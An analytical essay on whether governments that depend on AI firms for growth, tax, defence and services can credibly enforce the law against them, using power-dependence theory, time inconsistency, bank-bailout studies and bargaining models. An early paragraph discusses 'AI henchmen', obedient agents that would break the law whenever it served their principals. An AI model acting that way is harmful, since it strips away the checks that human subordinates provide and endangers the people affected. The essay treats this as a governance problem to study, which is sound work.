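# Government Dependence on AI Firms and the Credibility of Enforcement

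## Why dependence matters for enforcing the law on AI firms

Artificial intelligence (AI) firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the large models that businesses, armies and public offices now use. Governments must enforce the law against these firms, but they also rely on them for economic growth, tax revenue, defence and public services. Punishing a firm can therefore hurt the country that relies on it, and a government that foresees the damage may decide not to punish. The same problem has long existed in banking, military procurement and oil states.

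Dependence matters for AI safety because much safety research is trying to build obedient AI, which reliably does what its principal (the person or organisation whose orders it follows) wants, whether or not that is lawful or good for others. Obedience would remove the danger of a machine pursuing its own aims, but not the danger of a principal who gives bad orders. It might make such a principal more dangerous, because human subordinates sometimes refuse, talk to a journalist, or worry about prison. O'Keefe and co-authors (2025), writing in the Fordham Law Review, therefore want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law for their principals, and argue that agents will not follow the law by default. A companion article in Lawfare uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law whenever it served their principal and that have no innate fear of punishment. The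 article is mostly about officials as principals, but its reasoning also applies to company executives.

Many people would instead let the AI obey and punish the human who gave the order. If a court can fine or jail people for giving unlawful orders, they have a reason not to give them, and an obedient AI is then less likely to act unlawfully. This works only to the extent that courts can enforce the law against whoever gives the orders. They can do so against a shopkeeper, but it is less certain that they can against a company the state itself needs.

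### What enforcement needs

Enforcement means detecting a breach of the law and imposing a penalty or an order that the offender must obey. This requires both the authority to impose the sanction and the will to do so.

Violations by AI firms are already hard to detect. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, point to OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4, which complicates the work of any oversight body. Authority over these firms can also be lacking. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that, at a United Nations summit in 2024, states committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international human rights law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Sanctions are more readily available. Singh and Reuel list heavy fines, antitrust break-ups, export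 controls and, as the most extreme measure, cutting a firm off from the electricity grid.

Will is a separate ingredient of enforcement from authority and sanctions, as a case from Chesterman's essay shows. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain advanced models. The next administration had the authority and a sanction to enforce the rule, but it chose not to and moved to rescind it. Dependence on AI firms may not have been the reason, since new presidents often drop their predecessors' rules. But dependence affects will more directly than it affects the other ingredients.

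To see why, it helps to picture the penalties as a sanction ladder, the range open to an enforcer from warnings and fines at the bottom up to loss of licence, exclusion from government contracts, seizure or break-up. Each rung has a public cost, meaning the harm that punishing the firm does to the government and to people who rely on the firm. An ordinary fine takes money from shareholders, and the service runs as usual the next morning. Exclusion from contracts takes away something officials were using. So the public cost tends to climb with the ladder, and the penalties that a very rich firm would fear are often the ones that hurt everybody else. (Fines are no way round this. One large enough to sink the company costs the public as much as closing it.)

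Suppose a regulator thinks that suspending an AI supplier would prevent $5 billion of future lawbreaking, but would also stall welfare payments and do $8 billion of harm. It will probably hold off. If another supplier could take over within a week, reducing the harm to $1 billion, the regulator would go ahead, although the offence and the law are the same. In the first case, the supplier is an indispensable firm, meaning that the government needs its service and cannot replace it in time without unacceptable expense or disruption. Threatening such a firm with the most severe penalties may not be credible, because a threat is credible only if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

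### Dependence as a source of power

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) set out the standard account of how needing someone gives that person power over you. Emerson argued that calling someone powerful means nothing until one specifies over whom. He therefore objected to ranking people or groups as more or less "powerful", as if power were a trait like height.

Emerson defined the dependence of A on B by two quantities. It rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B helps A to reach, and it falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts, so a rival supplier who would need three years and a new data centre is only a weak alternative. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Then he equated the two:

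power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

If A is a firm and B is a government, the firm's power over the government equals the government's dependence on the firm, and the government's power over the firm equals the firm's dependence on the government. Emerson called the difference between the two a power advantage. He gave no formula for computing dependence because he thought its exact form was an empirical matter, so the equations show the direction in which power shifts but not by how much.

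Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when one side makes a demand and the other resists. A regulator that never brings a case against an AI firm may have found nothing wrong or may have given up in advance, and its record looks the same either way. Power that arises in one area can also affect others. Emerson gives the example of a man who depends on another for love and respect and lets himself be drawn into crime. Similarly, officials might treat a company more gently in a privacy case because it supplies the army. When both sides depend heavily on each other, their power does not cancel out, because each can still do the other great harm. Later writers call this mutual dependence.

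Emerson also described four "balancing operations" that the weaker side can use to reduce the imbalance. A government could want the firm's services less, perhaps by keeping enough trained staff to work without them. It could cultivate other suppliers. It could raise the value that the firm places on what the state provides. Or it could close off the firm's alternatives by forming a coalition, for instance with other governments to which the firm might otherwise move. He separately described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values until giving in no longer hurts. Ministers who cannot risk enforcing a rule may come to believe that the rule was never much good, which relieves their discomfort but does not reduce the imbalance.

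### Four channels of dependence

Governments come to depend on AI firms through growth and markets, tax revenue, defence, and public services.

Singapore is an example of a government that may depend on technology firms for economic growth. Its technology industry, which includes more than AI, contributed 17.7% of national output in 2024, according to Singh and Reuel. They raise the possibility that firms could deter strict oversight there merely by threatening to relocate.

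The clearest example of government dependence on AI firms for tax revenue is fictional. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario set in 2032 in which AI companies generate most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them, economic models predict collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly". The underlying argument is that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and would lose that reason if the money came from a few firms.

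Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 while American forces were using the company's model, Claude, to support operations in Iran. Dependence did not stop the Pentagon from punishing the firm, but it meant that the Pentagon was punishing a supplier whose product it was using in a war.

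*Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that the United States increasingly performs core executive functions through private digital infrastructure. If a tax office sorted its returns with one company's model, and had rewritten its procedures and retrained its staff around it, switching would be slow, expensive and risky even if a rival model were just as good. Procurement specialists call this vendor lock-in.

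The channels differ in whether the government depends on the AI industry or on a particular firm. Tax revenue and the stock market depend mostly on the industry, because if one firm loses its licence, competitors may pick up its customers and pay the tax instead. A ministry locked into one firm's software, by contrast, depends on that firm. By Emerson's definition, a country could therefore depend heavily on AI as a whole and still be free to punish any single AI company, provided the others had room to take over its work.

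### Too big to fail, too big to govern, and capture

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to rescue it. It is too big to govern when the government relies on it so heavily that it will not enforce the law against it. The two often go together, but a state might rescue a bank and prosecute its directors in the same year, and a hugely profitable company in no danger of collapse might still be one that no minister dares to suspend. Warnings about AI have so far tended to borrow the banking phrase. *Is AI Too Big to Fail*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Fulcrum, predicted that the public would have to rescue AI labs that got into financial trouble, because markets, leading businesses and essential government services had come to depend on them. That warning concerns rescue rather than enforcement. A government that could not bear to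 lose a lab would also hesitate to cause that loss itself, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Dependence differs from regulatory capture, at least in capture's narrower meaning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a well-known definition of capture that has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention; in the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Capture typically works through lobbying, campaign donations and jobs for former officials, all of which influence what officials believe or want. Dependence changes the consequences of punishing a firm, so an official who had never met a lobbyist, and who thought the firm plainly guilty, could still decide that suspending it would do more harm than good.

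The bank rescues of 2008 are the best evidence that government dependence can give firms influence without lobbying. American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* reports a comparison of bailouts in the United States and five European countries. Except in France and Denmark, governments, supervisors and central banks designed the plans, often against the will of individual banks that insisted they were only temporarily short of cash. On this account, the rescue would have come even if the bankers had done nothing to seek it. The same essay cites a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues in Washington that found almost no relationship between money spent and policy change. However, banks had lobbied for decades over the rules that governed their business, and the essay counts those earlier victories among the reasons governments had so little choice in 2008.

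Research on AI firms has concentrated on capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One mechanism, "economic coercion of government", comes close to dependence. One of the researchers applied that label to a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up, which was reported as an attempt to build ties with the German government. The team then narrowed the category to explicit threats and dropped the label. This rule is sensible for a study that works from press reports, but it excludes governments that hold back without having been threatened. Elsewhere, the paper does treat partnerships that make agencies dependent as a form of capture. Here it is more useful to define capture narrowly and treat dependence separately,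 because the remedies for capture, such as rules on lobbying and on officials' later employment, do not help a ministry that has only one supplier.

Companies can also influence policymakers through voters. Culpepper and Thelen (2018), in *It's Hard to Unplug from the Matrix*, use "platform power" to mean the deference that policymakers show to companies through which large numbers of consumers get goods, services and information. They distinguish it from lobbying and from the threat to withdraw investment. Once hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot every week, their annoyance at losing it is one of the drawbacks for the public of switching it off.

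### Three views

One view is that a state's threats against a firm lose credibility when the state depends on that firm. It goes back to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1977 of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's dealings with the state government of Brandenburg. 80,000 Hours expects a stronger effect if AI firms ever come to fund the state, with governments mostly catering to them.

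Others hold that firms need the state at least as much as it needs them. Much of the support for this view comes from Singh and Reuel, who note that AI companies need electricity, chips and legal permission to operate. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos (2026), a former UNESCO official, adds that they need access to markets. Chesterman, whose position is between these two views, thinks that AI companies have made "vast proportions of the economy dependent on their success", but also that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves.

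A third position is that governments can make enforcement credible by preparing for it. Ramos wants democracies to build institutions and capacities so that they don't need to rely on private companies, and to do so before inaction does too much harm. The Fulcrum's piece looks for lessons in the faults of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis.

In Emerson's terms, these people disagree about what alternatives the government and the firm have. Those who think the threats are empty believe the government has no alternative to the firm. Their opponents reply that the firm has no alternative to the government either, and the advocates of preparation think the government can build an alternative if it starts early enough.

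## The view that a dependent government cannot carry out its threats

According to the view that dependence makes a state's threats empty, a government may have honest officials, adequate laws and proof that an AI firm has broken one of them, and still do nothing. The firm's managers may have counted on this when they broke the law. The view assumes only that officials do what is best for the public each time they have to decide.

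*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how such officials can leave everyone worse off. One of its examples is a flood plain where, for the good of society, nobody should build. Once houses stand there, however, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. The best policy to announce would be that the government will never build dams, but nobody would believe it.

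Kydland and Prescott also wrote this time inconsistency down for two periods. Let S be the welfare of society, π2 the policy of the second period, and x1 and x2 what people do in each period. People choose x1 partly by what they expect π2 to be. A government that picks π2 when the second period arrives takes x1 as given, because nobody can change the past. A government that could fix π2 beforehand would also count this term:

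(∂x1/∂π2) × [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)]

The factor in front is how much people change their earlier behaviour when they expect a different later policy, and the bracket is the value of that change to society. In law enforcement, the factor in front is deterrence. An official deciding whether to punish a breach leaves it out because punishment can no longer prevent that breach. As Kydland and Prescott stressed, such an official is not stupid, evil or short-sighted.

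Time inconsistency can also tempt governments to be too harsh. Once an inventor has made something, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy the invention. Yet hardly anyone proposes this, because people accept that patents have to be judged as a lasting rule. So governments sometimes keep to policies they would be tempted to drop case by case, unlike in the flood plain example.

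### A small model of enforcement

The reasoning applies to a government and a firm in four steps. The government announces a penalty for breaking a rule. The firm decides whether to break the rule, which would gain it g. If it does, the authorities find out with probability p. The government then chooses whether to carry out the penalty. If it carries out the penalty, the firm loses s and the public loses L, but the government gains R because it discourages later breaches and keeps its word.

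The government acts only if R is at least as large as L. The firm's managers can work this out too. They expect an average loss of p × s if the government would act, and no loss if it wouldn't, and they obey when the expected loss is larger than g. Take g = 2, p = 0.5 and R = 3, with all amounts in billions of dollars:

| Sanction | Cost to the firm (s) | Cost to the public (L) | Would the government act? | Firm's expected loss | Does the firm obey? |
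|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a firm that rivals can replace | 10 | 1 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Suspending an indispensable firm | 10 | 20 | No | 0 | No |
| Fining an indispensable firm | 6 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The government will not suspend the indispensable firm, because it would lose 20 to gain 3. Raising the firm's loss from suspension from 10 to 100 would not change this, and neither would perfect detection, although harsher penalties and better detection are legislators' usual remedies when companies ignore a law. Only a lower L or a higher R would help.

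### Why fines outlast suspensions

Dependence first removes the sanctions that interrupt a service, while a fine can still deter a firm that nobody dares to suspend.

This has limits when detection is poor. With p at 0.5, a fine has to exceed 4 to outweigh a gain of 2. Suppose the firm could pay up to 15 before it had to cut its service, which would raise L above 3. Any fine between 4 and 15 would then deter the breach. But if the authorities detected only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed 20, which is more than the government would be willing to impose. Since breaches by AI firms are hard to detect, dependent governments may often need heavier fines than they are willing to impose.

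A firm might also refuse to pay. Some harsher measure has to stand behind every fine, and if that measure were suspension, the government would again face a public cost of 20. Courts usually have gentler means. They can order the firm's bank to hand over the money, or its customers to pay their bills to the state, and neither has much reason to defy a court for the firm's sake. A fine therefore stays credible as long as the state can reach the firm's money without touching its machines. It is on weaker ground if the firm keeps its money abroad and its only assets within reach are the data centres that ministries rely on. (Open defiance would raise R, since everyone who owed the state money would be watching, but in this example R would have to rise from 3 to 20.)

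Even if the firm pays a fine, it may recover the money from the government. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned companies under socialism could go on losing money because the authorities kept covering their losses, which he called a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect to be rescued stop worrying about costs, including fines. A sole supplier could add the fine to the price of its next government contract or plead for a subsidy. If it recovered more than a third of a fine of 6, the expected loss would fall below 2 and breaking the rule would again be profitable.

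Britain had a similar experience after it rescued two large banks, RBS and Lloyds/HBOS, in 2008. Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* recounts that the government first demanded a 12% dividend from both, then put in more capital four months later. The dividend was a price for help, not a penalty, but a fine would raise the same difficulty, because a state that has bought a large share of a firm to save it bears part of any charge it imposes on that firm.

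### How firms become harder to punish

L depends partly on what the firm does. In the example, a firm that rivals can replace obeys the rule, while an indispensable firm breaks it and gains 2 each time. A firm would therefore be willing to spend up to 2 to raise L from 1 to anything above 3, or up to 20 if it expected ten chances to break the rule. Often it needn't spend anything for that purpose, because a better product, a lower price and a close fit with the customer's systems attract customers and also make a supplier hard to replace. A regulator looking for misconduct would see none while L was rising. Yet it is easier to act before L has risen, just as a ban on building in the flood plain is least disruptive while the land is still empty.

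What other firms do also matters. A government might not build flood defences for one house on the flood plain, but it would for a town. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, model this in banking. Their banks borrow for short periods to finance long investments, which is profitable until a crisis comes and they need fresh money. The central bank can help by lowering interest rates, but this affects the whole economy. Some of the harm grows with the amount the banks have to borrow. The rest, such as the bad projects that cheap money finances and the central bank's loss of credibility, is about the same however many banks it saves. The central bank won't accept that fixed harm for a few reckless banks, but it has little choice when nearly all of them are in trouble, so a bank that plays safe while the others gamble earns less.

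In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that can choose how closely their risks resemble one another's make them as similar as possible, which is the opposite of what standard finance theory predicts. Farhi and Tirole also summarise an earlier model by Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in which if one of two banks fails alone, the survivor can buy it at a profit. This gives the banks a reason to take different risks. If both fail, however, the government rescues both, so the banks copy each other when the rescue is worth more to them than the chance of a profitable purchase.

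The logic of these rescue models also applies to punishment. Imagine five AI suppliers, any of which could take over from another, and a profitable but unlawful way of collecting training data. Suppose that the authorities would discover it either at every firm that used it or at none. If only one firm uses it, the government can suspend that firm at a public cost of 1. If all five use it, suspending them all would cost 20 but be worth only 15 to the government, assuming each suspension is worth 3. The government would still benefit from suspending one of them at random. But each firm would then face only a fifth of the risk it would face if it were the only violator, and its expected loss of 1 would be less than its gain of 2.

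The government could respond by announcing the order in which it would suspend the firms. The firm at the top of the list would expect to lose 5 and would obey, which would put the next firm at the top, and so on. The plan works only if rivals have spare capacity and courts tolerate such a list, so it won't always be available, but firms that break the law together are less safe than one might infer from the banking models.

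Breaking up large firms might help less than expected. In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking up large banks achieves nothing, because small banks can all take the same risk as easily as large ones. They add that this would change if a large bank's failure did more harm in proportion to its size, as it well might. Similarly, a government that split up a dominant AI firm would gain little if the successor firms all ran on the same data centres and ignored the same rule.

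### Influence without lobbying

The firm doesn't have to ask for anything in any of these cases. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. Lindblom's "privileged position of business" is an early version of the idea, which he developed in "The Market as Prison" (1982). The political theorist Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the argument by asking why no party would double the minimum wage overnight. A government in a market economy can't order people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If business dislikes a reform, the result is unemployment or slow growth, even if nobody intended it as a punishment. Politicians foresee this "automatic punishing recoil", as Lindblom called it, and leave such reforms alone.

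Lindblom thought that the market holds change back without stopping it. Farrelly concludes that a society should push a reform through when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishments. This is close to the comparison of R with L, although Farrelly warns that the benefits and harms are often hard to compare.

Lindblom's argument implies that L includes the investment that other companies withhold after seeing one company punished. Kydland and Prescott similarly suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. But this part of L is probably smaller for an ordinary prosecution than for a sudden change of policy, because investors who obey the law have less to fear from a government that predictably punishes lawbreakers than from one that changes the rules after they have invested.

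Critics found little evidence of structural power, as Culpepper and Reinke acknowledge. Even Hacker and Pierson, who tried to revive the idea, gave it a modest role. They argued that the fear of losing investment can rule out some options but "cannot tell governments what to do", so lobbying decides the details. This limit is reasonable for welfare policy, which a government can design in many ways, but an enforcement decision is much narrower. If an official can only suspend a firm or leave it alone, the fear of disruption may be enough to decide the choice.

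Culpepper and Reinke argue that firms can also deliberately use structural power, which comes from their economic position. They call other forms of influence, such as lobbying or officials' hopes of a job with the firm, "instrumental" power. In October 2008 the British government wanted all its big banks to take state capital. HSBC, which made only about 20% of its profits in Britain, refused and threatened to go to court. Two healthy American banks, Wells Fargo and JP Morgan, disliked a similar plan but gave in, even though big American banks had far better access to their Treasury than British banks had to theirs. Wells Fargo and JP Morgan made most of their money in the United States, where regulators could hurt them. The comparison supports the claim that economic position can matter more than lobbying, but it also shows that this position may favour the state.

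Woll (2016) compared bank rescues across countries and agrees that differences in lobbying cannot explain them. Culpepper and Reinke emphasise a bank's open refusal, but Woll finds that the financial industry was strongest when it collectively did nothing and left the government to stabilise the economy. If the same is true of AI firms, their influence will be hard to document and the theory hard to refute, because there may be no threat, meeting or letter to find.

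### The benefits of seeming indispensable

Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay about OpenAI written when investors valued the company at $500 billion, applies this view to AI most clearly. Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would bail it out than from a bailout, and so isn't mainly seeking one. Officials who fear a stock market crash have a reason to keep helping the company with permits, energy and copyright, and investors feel safer putting money into it.

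Part of this impression comes from the stock market, whose rise owed much to AI. OpenAI has also made deals with many companies and foreign governments, which might plead for it if it got into trouble. AI is also becoming important to the economy and to national strategy. The White House adviser David Sacks pointed out that needing AI is not the same as needing OpenAI, but Leicht doubts that anyone could separate the two in practice. If OpenAI failed, it might bring down its partners and weaken general faith in AI. A government might therefore find it harder than it looks to punish one AI firm while keeping the rest of the industry healthy.

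The impression of government backing works best while nobody states it openly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government might provide a "backstop". Sacks said there would be no bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. Leicht considers this a serious setback for the company, because critics began to see a bailout in unrelated and sensible proposals, and the administration had publicly committed itself against one.

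Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments rescue firms for their jobs or their strategic value. The American carmakers employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, whereas OpenAI employs comparatively few, most of them in California. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument by suggesting that AI was worth less than people had believed. Other companies could use the data centres, chips and staff. And AI was so unpopular that a rescue could have become a liability for the White House.

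Leicht is writing about rescues and favours, and these reasons do not all apply equally to penalties. Unpopularity should make punishment easier, because voters may reward it. Having few jobs at stake lowers L. Reusable data centres make it less damaging to close a firm for good, but they do not help much in the first weeks after a suspension, when a ministry's software has stopped working. The strategic argument is probably stronger against punishment than for rescue, because a firm facing suspension may have the best model in the country, whereas a bankrupt firm has disappointed its investors.

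Officials also have to estimate L, and the supplier often knows more about it than they do. A firm that benefits from a high estimate has no reason to correct an overestimate. The government might then decline to punish a firm that it could have replaced.

### When reputation restores the threat

The main objection to this view is that a government deals with many firms over many years, so others will notice if it backs down once. In the model, this effect is part of R, and it can be large. If sparing one firm would lead to ten further breaches, each doing 2.5 units of harm, R would be 25. The government would then suspend even a supplier whose absence would do the public 20 units of harm.

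Game theorists once had trouble explaining why anyone would build such a reputation. In a puzzle devised by Reinhard Selten, a chain store faces possible competitors in one town after another. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will not start a costly price war. The competitor in the town before can work this out and knows that a price war there would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs, so that the store might be one that prefers to fight. Even a store that does not prefer to fight can then benefit from being tough early on, because later competitors remain unsure which kind of store they face.

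Doubt can help a government in the same way. If managers think the government will carry out a suspension with probability q, their expected loss is p × q × s. They obey if q is above 0.4 for a suspension that would cost the firm 10, or above 0.08 for one that would cost it 50. A threat can therefore work even when the government probably wouldn't carry it out, so a dependent state's threats are not necessarily empty when firms cannot tell how much disruption ministers would accept.

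There is good evidence that regulators' reputations matter. Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* and found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as the effect on the fined plant. But a fine does not normally stop a plant from operating, so this is evidence about the kind of sanction whose credibility dependence threatens least.

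The other plants also had reason to think that they might be next. Firms have less reason to think so when a government spares an indispensable supplier. A small software company that knows it is easy to replace can see why the government spared the supplier, and it has no reason to expect the same treatment. So the government keeps most of its reputation with ordinary firms and mainly risks its hold over the few others that it cannot replace. But the spared firm may itself break the rule again every year. With enough repetition, R could still exceed L, especially if a suspension pushed ministries to find another supplier and so made the next suspension less disruptive.

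Carrying out a threat causes disruption at once, while the benefits of a reputation for enforcement arrive over years, perhaps under a different government. A minister with an election in six months may give those benefits little weight. Kydland and Prescott noted that people revise their expectations of policy as soon as an administration changes, so a successor might not inherit the reputation. An independent regulator with a long term of office has more to gain from such a reputation, particularly if it supervises several firms that are about equally hard to replace and punishes them in public.

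Farhi and Tirole also show how dependence can outweigh a reputation. In one version of their model, a central banker would like to rescue banks, but the public thinks the banker may be a tougher type who never does. A rescue reveals that the banker is not tough, and the next generation of banks takes more risks. If the public initially thought toughness likely enough, the prospect of that added risk deters the banker from a rescue, but only as long as the rescue is worth less than the reputation. The value of the reputation does not depend on how much the troubled banks have invested, but the value of saving them rises with that investment. For AI, this would mean that a reputation strong enough to support a threat when one ministry relies on a firm may be too weak when twenty do.

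## The view that firms need the state at least as much as it needs them

On this view, a government that quarrels with an AI firm may lose a service it needs, but the firm could lose much more. It needs courts to collect its bills, permits to build data centres and visas to hire foreign engineers. The dependence is therefore mutual, and managers shouldn't assume that no minister would dare to act against them, because their company might not last long if one did.

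Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist who studied multinational companies, thought that states and firms were both legitimate institutions whose aims would inevitably clash. Eden (2000) recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* that Vernon also saw one asymmetry between them, which is that companies get their legal standing from the states they operate in and not the other way around.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is the least likely kind of organisation to turn extremely powerful AI into a de facto world government. The company's own government starts with far more "hard power", can monitor what the company does and can take it over by force. But a government strong enough to seize a company might still be unwilling to suspend it for a month.

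### What AI firms need from the state

The state can withdraw some kinds of support much faster than others. The speeds below are rough and assume a country with working courts.

| What the firm needs | How fast the state could withdraw it | What would soften the blow |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality (the right to own property, make contracts and sue as a company) and courts that enforce its contracts | Months or years | The firm keeps operating while it appeals |
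| Permits for new data centres | At once, for projects without approval | Existing sites keep running |
| Electricity from the grid | Hours physically, much longer if a court intervenes | Some sites have their own generators |
| Chips and export licences | At once, for new deliveries | Installed chips keep working |
| Visas for foreign staff | At once, for new applicants | Most existing staff can stay for a time |
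| Public contracts | Days to months | Private customers remain |
| Protection from theft and attack | At once | The firm can pay for its own security, up to a point |

Electricity looks like the strongest of these levers. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their use when it appeared. Some firms have reduced their exposure by generating power on site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the Colossus data centre in Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, uses gas turbines with a capacity of roughly 460 megawatts. But most operators treat on-site generation as a stopgap. The equipment typically takes American operators one to two years to obtain, costs more to run than a grid connection, and is difficult to scale to the largest sites.

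Some of the help that firms need from the state is hard to use as a threat. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copied them would have the product without paying to train it. Few companies could keep out a foreign intelligence service without their government's help. But a government that withdrew this help to punish a firm would make it easier for its own rivals to steal the technology, so the firm has little reason to fear losing it.

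The most usable threats stop a firm from growing without interrupting its present service. If officials refuse a permit for a new data centre, the welfare office's software keeps working, but the firm may lose a great deal. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of data centre costs, delay does more damage than expensive electricity, taxes or tariffs on servers. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione 2026) notes that in July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a moratorium on new data centres. Local opposition had also led to the cancellation of projects worth at least $85 billion over three years. Neither was a punishment for lawbreaking, but both show that public authorities and voters can hold back the industry's expansion without interrupting existing services.

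But permit offices and data protection regulators are usually separate bodies, and a court would probably strike down a refusal to connect a data centre if the real reason was a privacy offence. In the United Arab Emirates, according to the Carnegie Endowment, officials can direct state-owned utilities to favour AI projects, and presumably they could direct them to do the opposite. An American company, by contrast, deals with several utilities, grid operators, regulators and local governments, most of which have no part in enforcing AI law. Any one enforcer can therefore threaten to withhold only some of what firms need from the state.

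### How a bargain divides the gains

Bargaining power depends on which side would be left with more if the relationship ended, so mutual dependence does not by itself favour the government. A standard bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose that the relationship between a government and its AI supplier is worth 100 a year to the two of them together. If it ended, the government would have 30 left, because it could fall back on older software and extra clerks. The firm would have 10, from whatever business it could still do. These amounts are their outside options. If the government gets x from the relationship, the firm gets 100 − x. In Nash's solution, the two sides settle on the x that maximises the product of what each gains by agreeing:

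(x − 30) × (100 − x − 10)

The product is largest when x is 60, so the government gets 60 and the firm gets 40. Splitting the gain from an agreement equally gives the same answer. The outside options total 40 and an agreement adds 60, so the government gets 30 + 30 and the firm gets 10 + 30.

Now suppose that a second supplier appears, and the government could get 50 without the first firm. An agreement with the first firm now creates only 40 more than the outside options, and the government gets 50 + 20 = 70 while the firm gets 30. The second supplier has changed the division without doing any work. In general,

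government's share = (100 + government's outside option − firm's outside option) / 2

so every unit that the government adds to its outside option brings it half a unit, even if it never uses the alternative. The formula works equally well for the firm. If the government had only 10 to fall back on and the firm had 30, because it could sell abroad, the firm would get the 60. A more capable model might shift the numbers in this direction by making older software a worse substitute.

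The "share" could include things other than money, such as the firm accepting inspections or not contesting a fine. The equal split also assumes that both sides can wait equally long for an agreement, which is doubtful when a minister has to pay benefits on Friday and the firm has billions in the bank. But a rich firm that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may be less able to wait than the government.

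### The obsolescing bargain

Vernon thought that the outside options change over time, usually in the state's favour. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described the "obsolescing bargain" between a multinational company and the country in which it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before it invests, the company can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, which gives the host leverage. Local people meanwhile learn how to run the mine. The government then asks for higher taxes or stricter conditions, and in the extreme case takes the whole business.

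In the example, suppose the firm could earn 40 elsewhere before building anything. It would get 55 and the government 45. Once the firm has built its plant, its outside option falls to 10 and its share to 40.

A firm that foresees this may not come. A second supplier would cut its share to 30, less than the 40 it could have earned in another country. The government may therefore have to promise at the start not to use its later power, and it will be tempted to break that promise once the plant is built. The same time inconsistency arises with patents, which governments are tempted to cancel. An investment treaty is one way to make the promise believable, but a badly drafted one could hinder later enforcement.

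The evidence for Vernon's idea comes mainly from mines and oil wells. In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper businesses of two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott. Eden and colleagues recount that Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received no compensation, whereas Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and recovered nearly the full value of its investment. A company can thus raise the cost of taking its mine even though it cannot move the mine.

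The idea fits manufacturing badly. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power helped explain how hosts and companies dealt with each other, but it did not steadily pass to the host. Factories tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, and their owners' knowledge is harder to copy. A company that keeps bringing in new technology also gives the host a reason to keep treating it well. In Mexico's car industry, power shifted from the government to the companies. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter, and it grew weaker as they built ties with local suppliers and customers.

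### Data centres and model weights

Like a mine, an AI data centre is tied to its site. It is a large building with a grid connection that may have taken years to get. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a company is easier for a government to inspect, regulate and negotiate with if it has sunk capital into the government's territory than if it serves that territory from another continent.

But computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre, and most of that is chips, which a company can in principle remove and which soon become outdated. A government that seized the site would own ageing chips and need someone to sell it newer ones. So the host government has less hold over the firm than it would over the owner of a copper mine. On the other hand, the firm has to come back every few years for more chips, more power and perhaps another export licence, and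 each request reopens negotiations.

Model weights hardly fit Vernon's idea. A company can copy them to another country in hours, so no government can gain leverage by seizing the only copy. A host government might try to copy the weights and run the model itself, but its version would fall behind without the company's updates. The longer a ministry has built its work around the model, the more it would miss those updates. As in the Mexican car industry, the customer's growing reliance can outweigh the supplier's fixed investment in the host country.

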